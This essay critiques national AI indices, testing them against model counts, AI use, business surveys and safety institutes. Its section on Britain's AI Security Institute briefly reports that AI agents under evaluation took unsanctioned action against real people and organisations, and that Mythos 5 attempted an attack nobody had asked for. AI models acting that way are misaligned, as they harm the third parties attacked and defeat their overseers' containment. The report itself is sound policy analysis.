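Some of China's strength is also missing from the financial indicators. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China in 2025 and $285.9 billion in the United States, but Chinese government funds also deployed an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. An unknown share of that went to AI, so the private figures understate China's AI spending.

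American companies argue that the test scores overstate China's ability. They accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, a short lag shows that a country can follow the leaders closely, which is easier than leading. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) relays Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

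His second point is weaker than it looks because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and developers had finished that base model before the summer's defences could affect it. But distillation does not replace the engineers and computers that a three-trillion-parameter model requires. Even if distillation shortened the lag, China would remain far closer to the United States than to any country in the middle of the table.

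China's shortage of chips is a better reason to doubt that it will keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if China cannot obtain foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. So far, though, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a tenth of the world's computing power, which suggests that a country's share of chips is a poor guide to the quality of its best model.

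### India: first on LinkedIn, few models

India ranks first in the world on LinkedIn's measure of AI skills and third in the latest Stanford composite, but it has a much shorter record of building large models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists two models that the Indian company Sarvam released in March 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 29 times as many parameters as the larger one.

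A smaller model may still serve its users well. The notable-model count is likely to undervalue such models because it favors those with state-of-the-art results and citations, while a developer in India may care more about good performance in Tamil or Marathi at a price local firms can afford. The fair conclusion is that Indian companies can train moderately sized models but have yet to release one that rivals the best from China or the United States.

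Even if India's high LinkedIn score is accurate, it may be a poor measure of the country's ability to build advanced AI, because many of the engineers who list AI skills probably adapt and maintain systems they didn't build. Others work for foreign companies. An engineer in Google's Bengaluru office counts toward India's skill figures, but the model she helps train may well count as American. India's low LinkedIn coverage may also raise the score.

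Training a large model also requires computing power, which engineers' skills can't replace. A country can have plenty of capable people but no company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. A profile count measures the supply of skilled people but not computing power, which seems to be the scarcest input.

### How two countries can make an index look valid

Composite indices often correlate well with counts of notable models, which their publishers could cite as evidence of validity, but the correlation may come almost entirely from the top two countries. The 2025 release of Stanford's tool scores the United States at 78.60, China at 36.95, India at 21.59, South Korea at 17.24 and Britain at 16.64. Assuming India released no notable models in 2025, the correlation between these scores and the countries' model counts is 0.95.

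The correlation is 0.95 with the United States and China included and −0.50 without them. The second figure would stay negative if India had released as many as three models. Three countries are far too few to prove that the index is wrong, but the negative figure shows that the 0.95 contains hardly any information about the countries below the top two.

Almost any measure on which the United States and China lead would pass the first test. For example, the five countries' medal totals at the 2024 Paris Olympics (126, 91, 6, 32 and 65) have a correlation of 0.89 with the same model counts. Stanford's tool is even more likely to pass because a count of notable models is one of its inputs.

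A government that uses an index to judge its own position usually wants to know whether it is ahead of its peers. This makes the order of the middle-ranked countries the more useful test of an index, and it is also the harder one. The 2025 release of the Vibrancy Tool does better on this test, moving South Korea up to fourth, but it still ranks India higher.

Model counts are too coarse to test the indicators well. Five places are tied on one model each, and a single release would break the tie. Europe has two, apparently one each from Britain and France, so Germany, eighth in the November 2024 composite, probably has none. A better measure would be how far each country's best model lags behind the leaders, calculated as Raschka does for China. It would rank a country with one excellent model above a country with several mediocre ones. Epoch AI's table of test scores lists each developer's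 country, so anyone could make the calculation for South Korea, France or the Emirates.

### Do talent and usage come first?

Defenders of talent and usage data can reply that these indicators predict future capability. An engineer who adds machine learning to her profile this year may start a laboratory in five years, and a country with many keen users may give local developers the customers and data they need. On this view, India's score is a forecast, and Sarvam's models may be the first sign that the forecast is right.

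The 2025 model count offers a small test of the 2023 composite, whose data are two years older. The composite got the top two countries right, but the same two would have been right in most recent years. Below them, it ranked Britain, India, the Emirates and France ahead of South Korea, which released eight times as many notable models in 2025 as Britain or France. The Emirates' score was reasonable for its time. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in 2023, and Stanford HAI estimates that training it produced more than half as much carbon dioxide as training GPT-4 did, which suggests a very large training run. The counts don't show whether the country has kept up.

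AI use seems to have followed model releases more often than it preceded them. China's measured AI use jumped in the months after DeepSeek released R1. South Korea ranked 25th in AI use at the start of the year in which it released its eight notable models, and its later climb may be due more to GPT-5 than to Korean developers. Neither case supports the idea that a country's people must adopt AI before its companies can build it.

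Research output may be a better early sign. Chinese researchers accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, just before Chinese models caught up in test scores. This is only one country, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The number of researchers per head is a worse guide than their total output. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, but Singapore released one notable model in 2025 and Switzerland apparently none.

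Talent data may still predict a country's ability to build advanced AI in the long run, but no one can test that claim until it specifies how long changes in talent take to affect model output. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 80 percent in the last year alone, which could provide a test. If the delay is about five years, most of the damage to American model-building would appear around 2030.

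## Do the indicators track a country's ability to put AI to productive use?

Developers in the United States release more notable AI models than developers in any other country, but Microsoft estimates that 20 economies had a larger share of people using AI in the second quarter of 2026. Economists were studying the difference between the ability to invent a technology and the ability to use it well long before anyone published an AI index.

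*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, introduced the term for a firm's ability to spot useful outside knowledge, take it in and make money from it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on how much related knowledge the firm already has. A bank without statisticians, for example, may not know how to judge a credit-scoring model or what to ask its seller. Research spending therefore produces inventions and also maintains a firm's ability to understand other people's. Because absorptive capacity builds on itself, a firm that neglects a field early may not notice later that it is falling behind. It also depends on more than what individual employees know, since those who follow outside developments have to share them with colleagues who could use them.

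Moses Abramovitz had already made a similar argument about countries in 1986. He argued that poorer countries catch up with richer ones only if they have enough "social capability", chiefly education and suitable institutions. Criscuolo and Narula (2008) joined the two ideas by extending Cohen and Levinthal's account from firms to whole economies, treating a country's capacity as more than the sum of its firms' capacities.

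National AI indices use this general idea but mostly drop the requirement that the knowledge be related to the technology. Years of schooling and broadband lines help a country absorb almost any technology, so high scores on these measures don't show that its firms know much about AI.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, brings lasting economic power to the country that spreads it through the most industries. The country that invents it or dominates the industry that makes it may gain much less. In the late nineteenth century, European universities led American ones in much of science, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, and machine production spread further there.

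Ding applied this argument to China in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023). He divided the indicators in an existing innovation ranking into those for producing new technology and those for spreading it. China ranked far lower on the indicators for spreading technology, so he concluded that people who judge the country by its research output overestimate its prospects. He compared China to the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists but an economy that made poor use of their work.

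Recent evidence on China is mixed. Microsoft estimates that 15.4 percent of working-age people there used AI in early 2025, close to the world average. This fits Ding's view, although Microsoft has limited data on China. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) points the other way. It used a language model to judge, for 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, whether typical employers could hand a meaningful part of the task to technology already on the market. The share of such tasks was highest in China, at 61.6 percent, and lowest in South Sudan, at 3.3 percent. This measure covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI, and it describes what employers could do, so China might have good conditions for spreading AI and still not have spread it.

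### Readiness scores and national income

The IMF designed its AI Preparedness Index to measure readiness to adopt AI, so we can test it by checking whether countries with high scores later use more AI. They almost certainly do, but so do rich countries in general. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between Microsoft's estimates of AI use and GDP per head. Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent more GDP per working-age person used Claude about 0.7 percent more, and that income accounted for 71 percent of the variation in use between countries. The IMF's index is even more closely tied to income. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), reports a correlation of 0.90 between the index and the logarithm of GDP per head across 85 countries.

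Levy Yeyati found that GDP per head and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 43 percent of the variation in the IMF's index, 39 percent in the Oxford Insights index and 3 percent in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool. The Stanford figure is low because the tool ranks 36 mostly rich or large countries on totals. He also found that Latin American countries score 6.4 points lower on the IMF's 100-point index than other countries with the same income.

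Income has a correlation of 0.90 with the IMF's index, so it alone accounts for about 81 percent of the index's variation, nearly twice Levy Yeyati's figure. For this index, that makes his conclusion that higher income is not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness doubtful. His data may be at fault, since one of his charts counts some countries more than once for the Oxford Insights index and seems to do the same for the IMF's.

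In the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) compared the same index with economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. He predicted each country's preparedness from its complexity and called a country an overperformer if it beat both the prediction and a minimum score for its income group. His overperformers include four of the five countries with the highest Claude use per head in Anthropic's September 2025 report (Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea), but also Ghana, India, Indonesia and Rwanda, which are all in the bottom quarter for Claude use. A fairer test may be whether these four poorer countries use AI more than others at their income level, but Mandon did not test his overperformers against use in his main comparison.

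Mandon also searched 67 historical, political and economic variables for the best predictors of the IMF's scores, and found that they included life expectancy, education and economic size in 1960. Because conditions in 1960 predict the scores so well, the index probably measures long-run development more than anything governments have done about AI.

### Removing the effect of income

Income is a confounder here, meaning a third factor that can make two measures rise and fall together even if neither has any bearing on the other. Partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree once the part that each shares with the confounder is removed:

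partial correlation = (index–use − index–income × use–income) ÷ √((1 − index–income²) × (1 − use–income²))

Each pair of words stands for the correlation between those two measures. If all three correlations are 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44. The index then accounts for 64 percent of the variation in AI use before the adjustment for income, and about 20 percent of the variation that income leaves unexplained after it.

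The published figures suggest that the IMF's index needs a correlation with AI use above about 0.75 to show that it measures more than income. If the index has a correlation of 0.90 with income, and AI use has a correlation of 0.83 with income, the index would have a correlation of about 0.75 with AI use even with no information beyond income. A publisher could easily present that figure as proof of validity. The calculation is rough, because the 0.83 uses ranks and the two figures cover different countries.

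Garg and colleagues published several comparisons before and after such an adjustment. The first row of the table compares the IMF's index with the share of exposed tasks for which AI is central, and adjusts only for income. The other rows use the overall share of exposed tasks, and adjust for income, internet use and region.

| Measure compared with the language model's scores | Countries | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
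|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 117 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Overall ChatGPT use | 109 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Claude use per head | 95 | 0.63 | −0.16 |
| Work-related share of ChatGPT use | 105 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Work-related share of Claude use | 95 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

These scores are not a readiness index, but they show that a score can appear to predict AI use almost perfectly and then lose nearly all of that predictive power after adjustment. The language model may have inferred a good deal from how rich each country is. The work-related rows are more encouraging because their correlations rose after the adjustment. This may be because people in rich countries also use chatbots more for personal matters, which lowers the share of work use there and hides the relationship in the unadjusted figures.

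Correlations this high also make the adjusted figures sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the IMF's index and income. If it were 0.90, their first result would change by about 0.04.

Adjusting for income also requires an assumption about how AI use changes with income. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, a critique of Anthropic's analysis, argues that when the effect of income is allowed to differ between poorer and richer countries, middle-income countries use AI more than their income predicts. A straight-line adjustment would not remove this excess, so an index that favoured middle-income countries could correlate with it by coincidence.

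### A readiness score against later use

Fan and Nguyen come closest to testing part of a readiness index against later use with income held constant. They used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations from August 2025 to February 2026, up to three years after the IMF's data. For each country, they multiplied the estimated hours AI saved by local wages, scaled the result up to all AI products and divided by GDP. They checked which national characteristics predicted the result in 86 countries.

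Income predicted time savings from AI well on its own, but not after Fan and Nguyen controlled for the regulation and ethics part of the IMF's index, internet use, the size of the service sector and other factors. The regulation score was by far the strongest predictor. It runs from 0 to 0.25, and a country that scored 0.05 higher had additional time savings worth about 0.45 percent of GDP.

The result gives the index only limited support. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that a regression can't cleanly separate the regulation score from income, because the two have a correlation of 0.80. They left out the other three parts of the index because those correlate too closely with income and regulation, so they didn't test the index as a whole. The regulation part is also based entirely on perceptions of law and government in general. The result plausibly means that people in well-governed countries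 get more out of AI, which is little evidence on whether governments should pass AI laws.

Fan and Nguyen also measured whether AI's benefits were spreading beyond well-paid occupations. Neither the regulation score nor income predicted which countries would see this happen between August 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic also found no sign between August and November 2025 that countries with low use were catching up or that leaders were pulling away. Six months is a short period, but a readiness score should eventually predict which countries catch up.

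### Breadth and depth of use

The share of people who use AI shows how widely a country uses it, but not how much difference it makes to their work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026 and found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36 percent in Britain and 26 percent in Italy. But Americans spent 5.2 percent of all their working hours using it, about twice the British share and more than three times the Italian one. Comparing countries only by the share of workers who use AI would greatly understate the American lead.

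Depth also concerns what people use AI for. Anthropic found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India in 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. India has a large software industry, so this may well be productive, but the concentration suggests that other industries have taken up AI much less. Anthropic's data only weakly support its claim that countries generally start with coding and branch out into education, science and business as use grows. Across countries, use per head accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the share of computing tasks.

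Anthropic also found that people in low-use countries more often delegate whole tasks to Claude, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. People in high-use countries more often work back and forth with it or ask it to explain things. It is hard to say which reflects deeper use. A worker who hands over a whole report may have reorganised her job around AI, or may just be passing on work she hasn't checked. Firms that build Claude into their own software also mostly delegate. In Anthropic's 2025 data, 77 percent of their use was automated, compared with about half of use on the chatbot's website. The later report also found that coursework makes up a larger share of use in the poorest countries than in richer ones, which may build skills but adds little to output now.

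Fan and Nguyen use a concentration index to compare each occupation's share of the time saved with its share of employment. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means nearly all the savings go to the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Even in the United States, professionals make up 23 percent of workers but account for 84 percent of the time saved.

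The index's very high values for poor countries are probably exaggerated. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds the count for any task that too few people in a country used Claude for. This is the main reason that about 29 percent of conversations are missing from the country data. In a country with only a few hundred sampled conversations, few tasks remain except the most common, such as fixing software. In 20 of the 81 countries with complete data, every remaining conversation belonged to one occupational group. As Claude gains users, more tasks will have enough users to be counted, so the index could fall even if the mix of users stayed the same.

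### What official business surveys add

The best independent benchmark for a country's ability to put AI to productive use is probably a statistical office's survey of firms. Eurostat's 2025 survey covered 157,000 firms with at least ten employees and asked that someone responsible for technology answer it. Bick and colleagues report that the share of EU firms using AI was 8 percent in 2021, about the same in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. The US Census Bureau added a question about AI to its business survey in September 2023. In early 2025, American firms were ahead of EU firms in using AI to produce goods or services, the only use that both surveys covered at the time.

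The table compares Eurostat's results with Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025.

| Country | Firms using AI (Eurostat) | Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | over 35% | 31.2% |
| Denmark | over 35% | 26.6% |
| Finland | over 35% | 25.6% |
| Netherlands | about 34% | 36.3% |
| Germany | 26% | 26.5% |
| Ireland | 20% | 41.7% |
| Poland | under 10% | 26.4% |
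| Bulgaria | under 10% | 25.4% |

Microsoft's figures put Denmark, Finland, Poland and Bulgaria within 1.2 points of each other, while Danish and Finnish firms were at least three and a half times as likely to use AI as Polish and Bulgarian ones. The figures seem to be similar because Microsoft blends in a world average where few people share data. It is less likely that people are using chatbots at home while their employers don't use AI, because Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between firms' use and workers' use across 33 countries in Eurostat's surveys. The estimates on which Misra and colleagues judged Denmark to be underperforming for its income may therefore be too low.

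The surveys, too, measure breadth of use, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee or all of them use AI. Results also differ between surveys. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, reports that about one in ten firms in Poland and Greece has moved beyond basic uses of AI, while Eurostat found fewer than one in ten using it at all. Across about 18 countries, the Milken Institute also found a correlation of 0.85 between institutional quality and the share of firms with more advanced uses, without adjusting for income.

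The rank correlation between countries' AI adoption rates in any two Eurostat surveys from 2021 to 2025 is above 0.8, and early leaders have mostly moved further ahead. To add predictive value, at least in Europe, a readiness index would therefore need to improve on a forecast that used only the previous survey. Garg and colleagues tried to predict AI use by industry in European countries that they had left out of the calculation. A model based on AI preparedness and fixed scores for each industry had a typical error of 11.7 percentage points, and adding the researchers' own country scores reduced it only to 10.8. These are large errors when the EU average is 20 percent, though use varies widely between industries.

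### Output and redesigned work

Productive use should eventually appear in measured output, usually as more output per hour worked, but firms often have to reorganise first. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings around machines with their own motors, a change that a count of factories with electricity would not have shown.

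Bick and colleagues provide some of the best evidence linking AI adoption to output. Across industries in 29 European countries, AI use that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 2 to 5 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth over periods ending in 2024. The relationship was small and insignificant for 2015 to 2019, before most firms had AI, which makes it less likely that the industries using more AI were growing faster all along. American industries showed a similar pattern. Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the growth, and firms that were already modernising in other ways may have adopted AI earlier.

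Estimates based on time saved measure output less directly. Fan and Nguyen value the time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP in their 86 countries, but the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on the assumed number of conversations. These figures rely on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would take with and without AI. An accountant who saves an hour may spend it on work that adds nothing to output. According to Fan and Nguyen, a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that most reported no measurable effect on productivity so far.

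Composite indices contain very little of this evidence. The IMF's index records neither AI use nor its results. The country figures that AI companies publish mostly miss the AI that firms build into their own software, where redesigned work is most likely to appear.

### The case for general indicators

Defenders of readiness indices can reply that skills, infrastructure and good government should predict productive use. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that what a country can absorb depends on what it already knows, and AI is too new to have a long record of use. On this view, holding income constant understates how well an index predicts use. If good schools make a country both richer and better at using AI, removing the effect of income also removes part of the effect of schools.

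This is a good argument for including schooling and broadband, and Denmark and Finland, which Mandon lists as overperformers, lead Europe in business use. But a forecast based on GDP per head would be nearly as good and take much less work. An index with four parts is meant to tell a government which part to improve, but the IMF's four parts correlate with one another at 0.86 to 0.91, so comparisons between countries can hardly show which of them matters.

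Some general indicators may deserve more weight than others. Bick and colleagues compared countries' business use of AI in 2025 with scores for the quality of factory management from 2013 and 2014, and found a correlation of 0.81. The scores thus predicted AI use more than ten years ahead, though the comparison covers only eight countries and does not adjust for income. Within countries, too, workers whose employers reward good performance use AI more, even after adjusting for occupation, industry and firm size. The IMF's index includes a similar measure, executives' opinions on whether pay follows productivity, but it is only one of 29 inputs.

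Bick and colleagues also show why a low rate of AI use need not mean low ability. The rate among European workers was on average 10.9 percentage points lower than among American workers, and differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points of the gap. Adjusting for these differences eliminated Sweden's gap. Adjusting also for whether employers encourage workers to use AI eliminated almost all of the average gap. Employer encouragement is much easier to change than an economy's mix of industries, but the IMF's inputs don't measure it.

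An index could also base its weights on results instead of its publisher's judgement. *From Vision to Validation* (2025) did this for public bodies in the Gulf states and gave infrastructure a weight of 0.75, governance 0.23 and organisational readiness 0.02. The low weight on organisational readiness seems inconsistent with the evidence on management, and may apply only to government offices at an early stage of adoption. Fitting weights for countries would require several years of comparable adoption data from many economies, and only Europe's surveys now come close to providing that.

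## Do the indicators track a country's ability to keep AI safe?

Business surveys can be used to check indicators of productive AI use, at least in Europe, but there is no equivalent for the ability to keep AI safe. The absence of serious AI accidents would not be a useful measure, because it may reflect good oversight, luck or a country having little AI. It is more useful to break the ability into parts and look for evidence of each.

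### Five parts of safety capacity

To keep AI safe, a government needs access to advanced models and people who can test them. It also needs to learn about incidents, have the legal power to act on what it learns, and be willing to use that power. The table lists direct evidence for each of these needs next to the closest thing AI indices usually count.

| Part | Direct evidence | What indices count |
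|---|---|---|
| Staff able to test advanced models | Technical staff, published evaluations | Safety papers by anyone in the country |
| Access to models | Agreements with developers, tests before release | Signatures on international declarations |
| Incident reporting | A duty on firms to report, a body that investigates | Incidents in the news, which lower the score |
| Legal power to act | Power to demand information, order changes or impose fines | Laws, strategies and guidelines |
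| Record of acting | Investigations, orders, fines | Government programmes |

A country's ability to keep AI safe can be split between governments. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, so Italy benefits from powers that Italian officials don't hold. In the United States, a California law of September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state.

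### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-documented case of the first two parts. The government founded it in 2023 and put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, while Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. In 2026 AISI published evaluations of at least five leading models, including an evaluation of China's Kimi K3 with the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

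AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its most demanding test so far, in which models try to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI built the network with a private security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. This version broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test was somewhat easier than planned.

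Few governments could have run this test, which took skilled staff, a developer's cooperation and help from a national cybersecurity agency. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". A test that two models pass on first use can't measure how much better the next one is, so a testing body has to keep building harder tests. A staff count or budget from two years ago is therefore weak evidence of what an institute can do now.

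The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are not evidence that AISI has legal power over AI releases. OpenAI released the model soon after AISI's tests ended, although it had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability and AISI's results supported that rating. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Nothing in the published record suggests that it could have delayed the release.

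Britain's record on incidents is mixed. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report, tightened its security and later analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack that nobody had asked for. An index that only counted incidents would lower Britain's score for this evidence of poor containment, without crediting the disclosure as evidence of good reporting.

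### Papers, speeches and public trust

The Responsible AI pillar in the 2024 edition of Stanford's Vibrancy Tool consists of six counts of papers submitted to academic conferences. Fattorini and colleagues admit that they have few indicators of responsible AI. The Policy and Governance pillar records whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often AI comes up in its legislature. Britain led the world in parliamentary mentions in 2023, the year it founded AISI, so the count may reflect some attention to safety. But a speech calling for stricter testing counts the same as one calling for tax breaks for data centres.

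One of the AGILE Index's four pillars is "AI Governance Effectiveness", but the measures reported for it don't show whether a regulator has prevented or corrected a harm. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports on this pillar through public trust in AI, the ratio of men to women among AI researchers, the digital inclusion of vulnerable groups, the openness of models and datasets, and publications on governance. Middle-income countries average 46 points on the pillar and high-income countries 43, partly because people in poorer countries tend to be more optimistic about AI. People may trust AI because their regulators do a good job or because they have heard little about its failures.

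The pillar on governance instruments covers laws, strategies and participation in international bodies. All 40 countries in the index have a national AI strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. The United States fell from first to second in the 2025 edition, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to its more lenient policy on AI legislation, citing the repeal of a 2023 executive order on AI safety. The lower score is partly fair, because the order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and the repeal ended that duty. But the score doesn't reflect that the American testing body, which began work under the same order, kept evaluating models.

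China moved into first place in the AGILE Index. Chinese public money funds the index, so readers have reason to check how it treats China, but home bias doesn't fully explain the result. Another Chinese governance index, from a centre linked to Fudan University, ranks the United States first, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

### An index of AI safety readiness

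*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind AGILE, scores 40 countries on six pillars: safety incidents and cybersecurity, national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and planning for risks to humanity's survival. The United States leads with 76.0 points, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Scores drop sharply between the Netherlands, 12th with 40.2, and Argentina, 13th with 27.9.

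This index comes closer than the others to measuring safety capacity because it records whether a country has an institution that works on AI safety. But it defines such institutions loosely. Its list includes Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the Security Ministry set up to use AI against crime, not to test AI systems. France's entry is an agreement between two public bodies to set up an evaluation programme.

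The pillar on laws has a similar weakness, because most of the laws it lists deal with ordinary cybersecurity, as the index acknowledges. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and several other entries are also bills. Such measures may help a government respond to an attack that uses AI, but they give it no authority over a company that trains a dangerous model.

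The pillar on existential risk partly measures the ability to build AI. Government plans carry 60 percent of the weight, and the researchers found no such plan in any country. The other 40 percent comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave to six AI companies. The highest was a D+, for Anthropic. Only the United States, Britain and China had a graded company, so countries without a leading developer scored nothing on this pillar.

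A country loses points for incidents recorded in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects them from news reports. The monitor's total rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024. Some of this rise must reflect wider use of AI, but some probably reflects journalists' greater interest after ChatGPT's release. As with the deductions in the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country whose press exposes failures may lose more points than one whose press ignores them.

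### How to earn 22 points for safety

Adeleke and colleagues publish their full scoring rules for the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, so it is possible to work out what a government must do to score well. One of the index's 17 policy indicators is Safety and Security. A country can earn up to 16 points on it for "frameworks", which include laws, strategies and guidelines, and up to six for government initiatives:

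framework points = type + scope + consultation + implementation + coverage

score = (framework points + 2 × number of initiatives) ÷ 22 × 100

The type of document affects the score most. The strongest kind of binding law receives 12 points, a guideline 7 and an active draft 1. Four other items add up to one point each: whether the document applies across sectors, whether the government consulted stakeholders, whether the document provides for implementation, and how much of the subject it covers. An exemption for defence and security lowers the score by 10 percent. Up to three initiatives count, and one of them can be an institution.

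The table applies the rule to five invented countries. Each document applies to all sectors and covers the whole subject, and the governments that passed laws consulted stakeholders.

| What the country has | Framework points | Initiative points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law with an implementing body and monitoring, plus three initiatives | 16 | 6 | 100 |
| The same law without an implementing body or monitoring, no initiatives | 15 | 0 | 68 |
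| A guideline, no initiatives | 9 | 0 | 41 |
| No framework, but a testing institute and two other programmes | 0 | 6 | 27 |
| No framework, but a testing institute | 0 | 2 | 9 |

A law that no one is assigned to implement earns more than seven times as many points as a working institute. Whether a document is binding also matters little, since a law would lose only one point if it were non-binding. When researchers record two frameworks, the rule averages their scores, so recording a weaker document alongside a good law can lower the score. For example, a 16-point law and a nine-point guideline average 12.5.

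Safety and Security makes up only 3 percent of the overall score. It is one of four policy indicators in the Trust and Safety dimension, and policy indicators make up 60 percent of each of the five dimensions (¼ × 0.6 × ⅕ = 0.03). An institute that counts as one initiative under this indicator adds about 0.27 points out of 100 to a country's total. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources has the same weight. If that share ranges from zero to 100 percent across countries, raising it by nine percentage points would add as much as founding the institute. Adeleke and colleagues found that removing the electricity indicator changed countries' ranks more than removing any other. Norway, which ranks first, generates nearly all its electricity from hydropower and wind.

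A country's overall rank can also hide a weaker result on safety. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reports that Jordan came 20th on labour and skills but 61st on trust and safety. The trust and safety score is therefore a better guide to safety than the overall rank, although it also includes indicators such as consumer protection and a general index of peace.

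### Scores and safety institutes

Whether a country has a national institute that tests AI is a rough measure of the first two parts of safety capacity. The table compares the Global Index on Responsible AI with the safety index. The last column uses the safety index's February 2025 list of institutions.

| Country | Responsible AI rank, 2026 (of 135) | Safety index rank, 2025 (of 40) | Safety institution by February 2025 |
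|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 28 | no |
| Italy | 2 | 14 | no |
| Ireland | 3 | 29 | no |
| France | 4 | 8 | yes |
| Britain | 7 | 2 | yes |
| Japan | 24 | 5 | yes |
| Canada | 25 | 7 | yes |
| United States | 27 | 1 | yes |
| South Korea | 37 | 4 | yes |
| Singapore | 40 | 6 | yes |
| China | 42 | 3 | yes |

Only two of the top ten countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, France and Britain, had such an institution. The eight countries with one had a median rank of 26. The two indices' rankings of the 35 countries they both cover are almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.02.

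The safety index matches the criterion much better, but this is not independent confirmation, because one of the index's six pillars scores the institutions and another gives credit for attending the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The criterion also has faults. The list is almost two years old, and Stanford HAI reports that government-backed safety institutes have since spread to more countries. Australia, for example, now has one that works with AISI. The criterion also counts very different bodies as a "yes". Of the eight, AISI has by far the strongest published record in the sources compared here.

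EU membership explains some of the high scores among countries without an AI safety institute. Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI can count the EU's AI Act as equivalent to a national law, and 15 of the index's top 20 countries are EU members. Counting the Act is reasonable for measuring legal protection, because it applies in countries such as Ireland and Latvia, but it is a poor measure of whether officials there could examine a model themselves.

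American scores have the opposite problem, because the index counts only national or federal frameworks, so California's duty to report incidents adds nothing. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index*, found that the United States ranked in the middle of another annual index, which covers democratic and rights-protecting AI policy, and suggested that state laws may have helped it. In governance rankings, the country with the most advanced models and a federal testing body can therefore place first, second, 27th or in the middle, depending mainly on which documents the rankings count.

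Nigeria ranks 38th on responsible AI, one place below South Korea and two above Singapore. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* notes Nigeria's difficulties with independent oversight and effective regulation. South Korea and Singapore both have safety institutes, so the ranking is hard to defend as a comparison of oversight in practice.

### Why platform data carry almost no information

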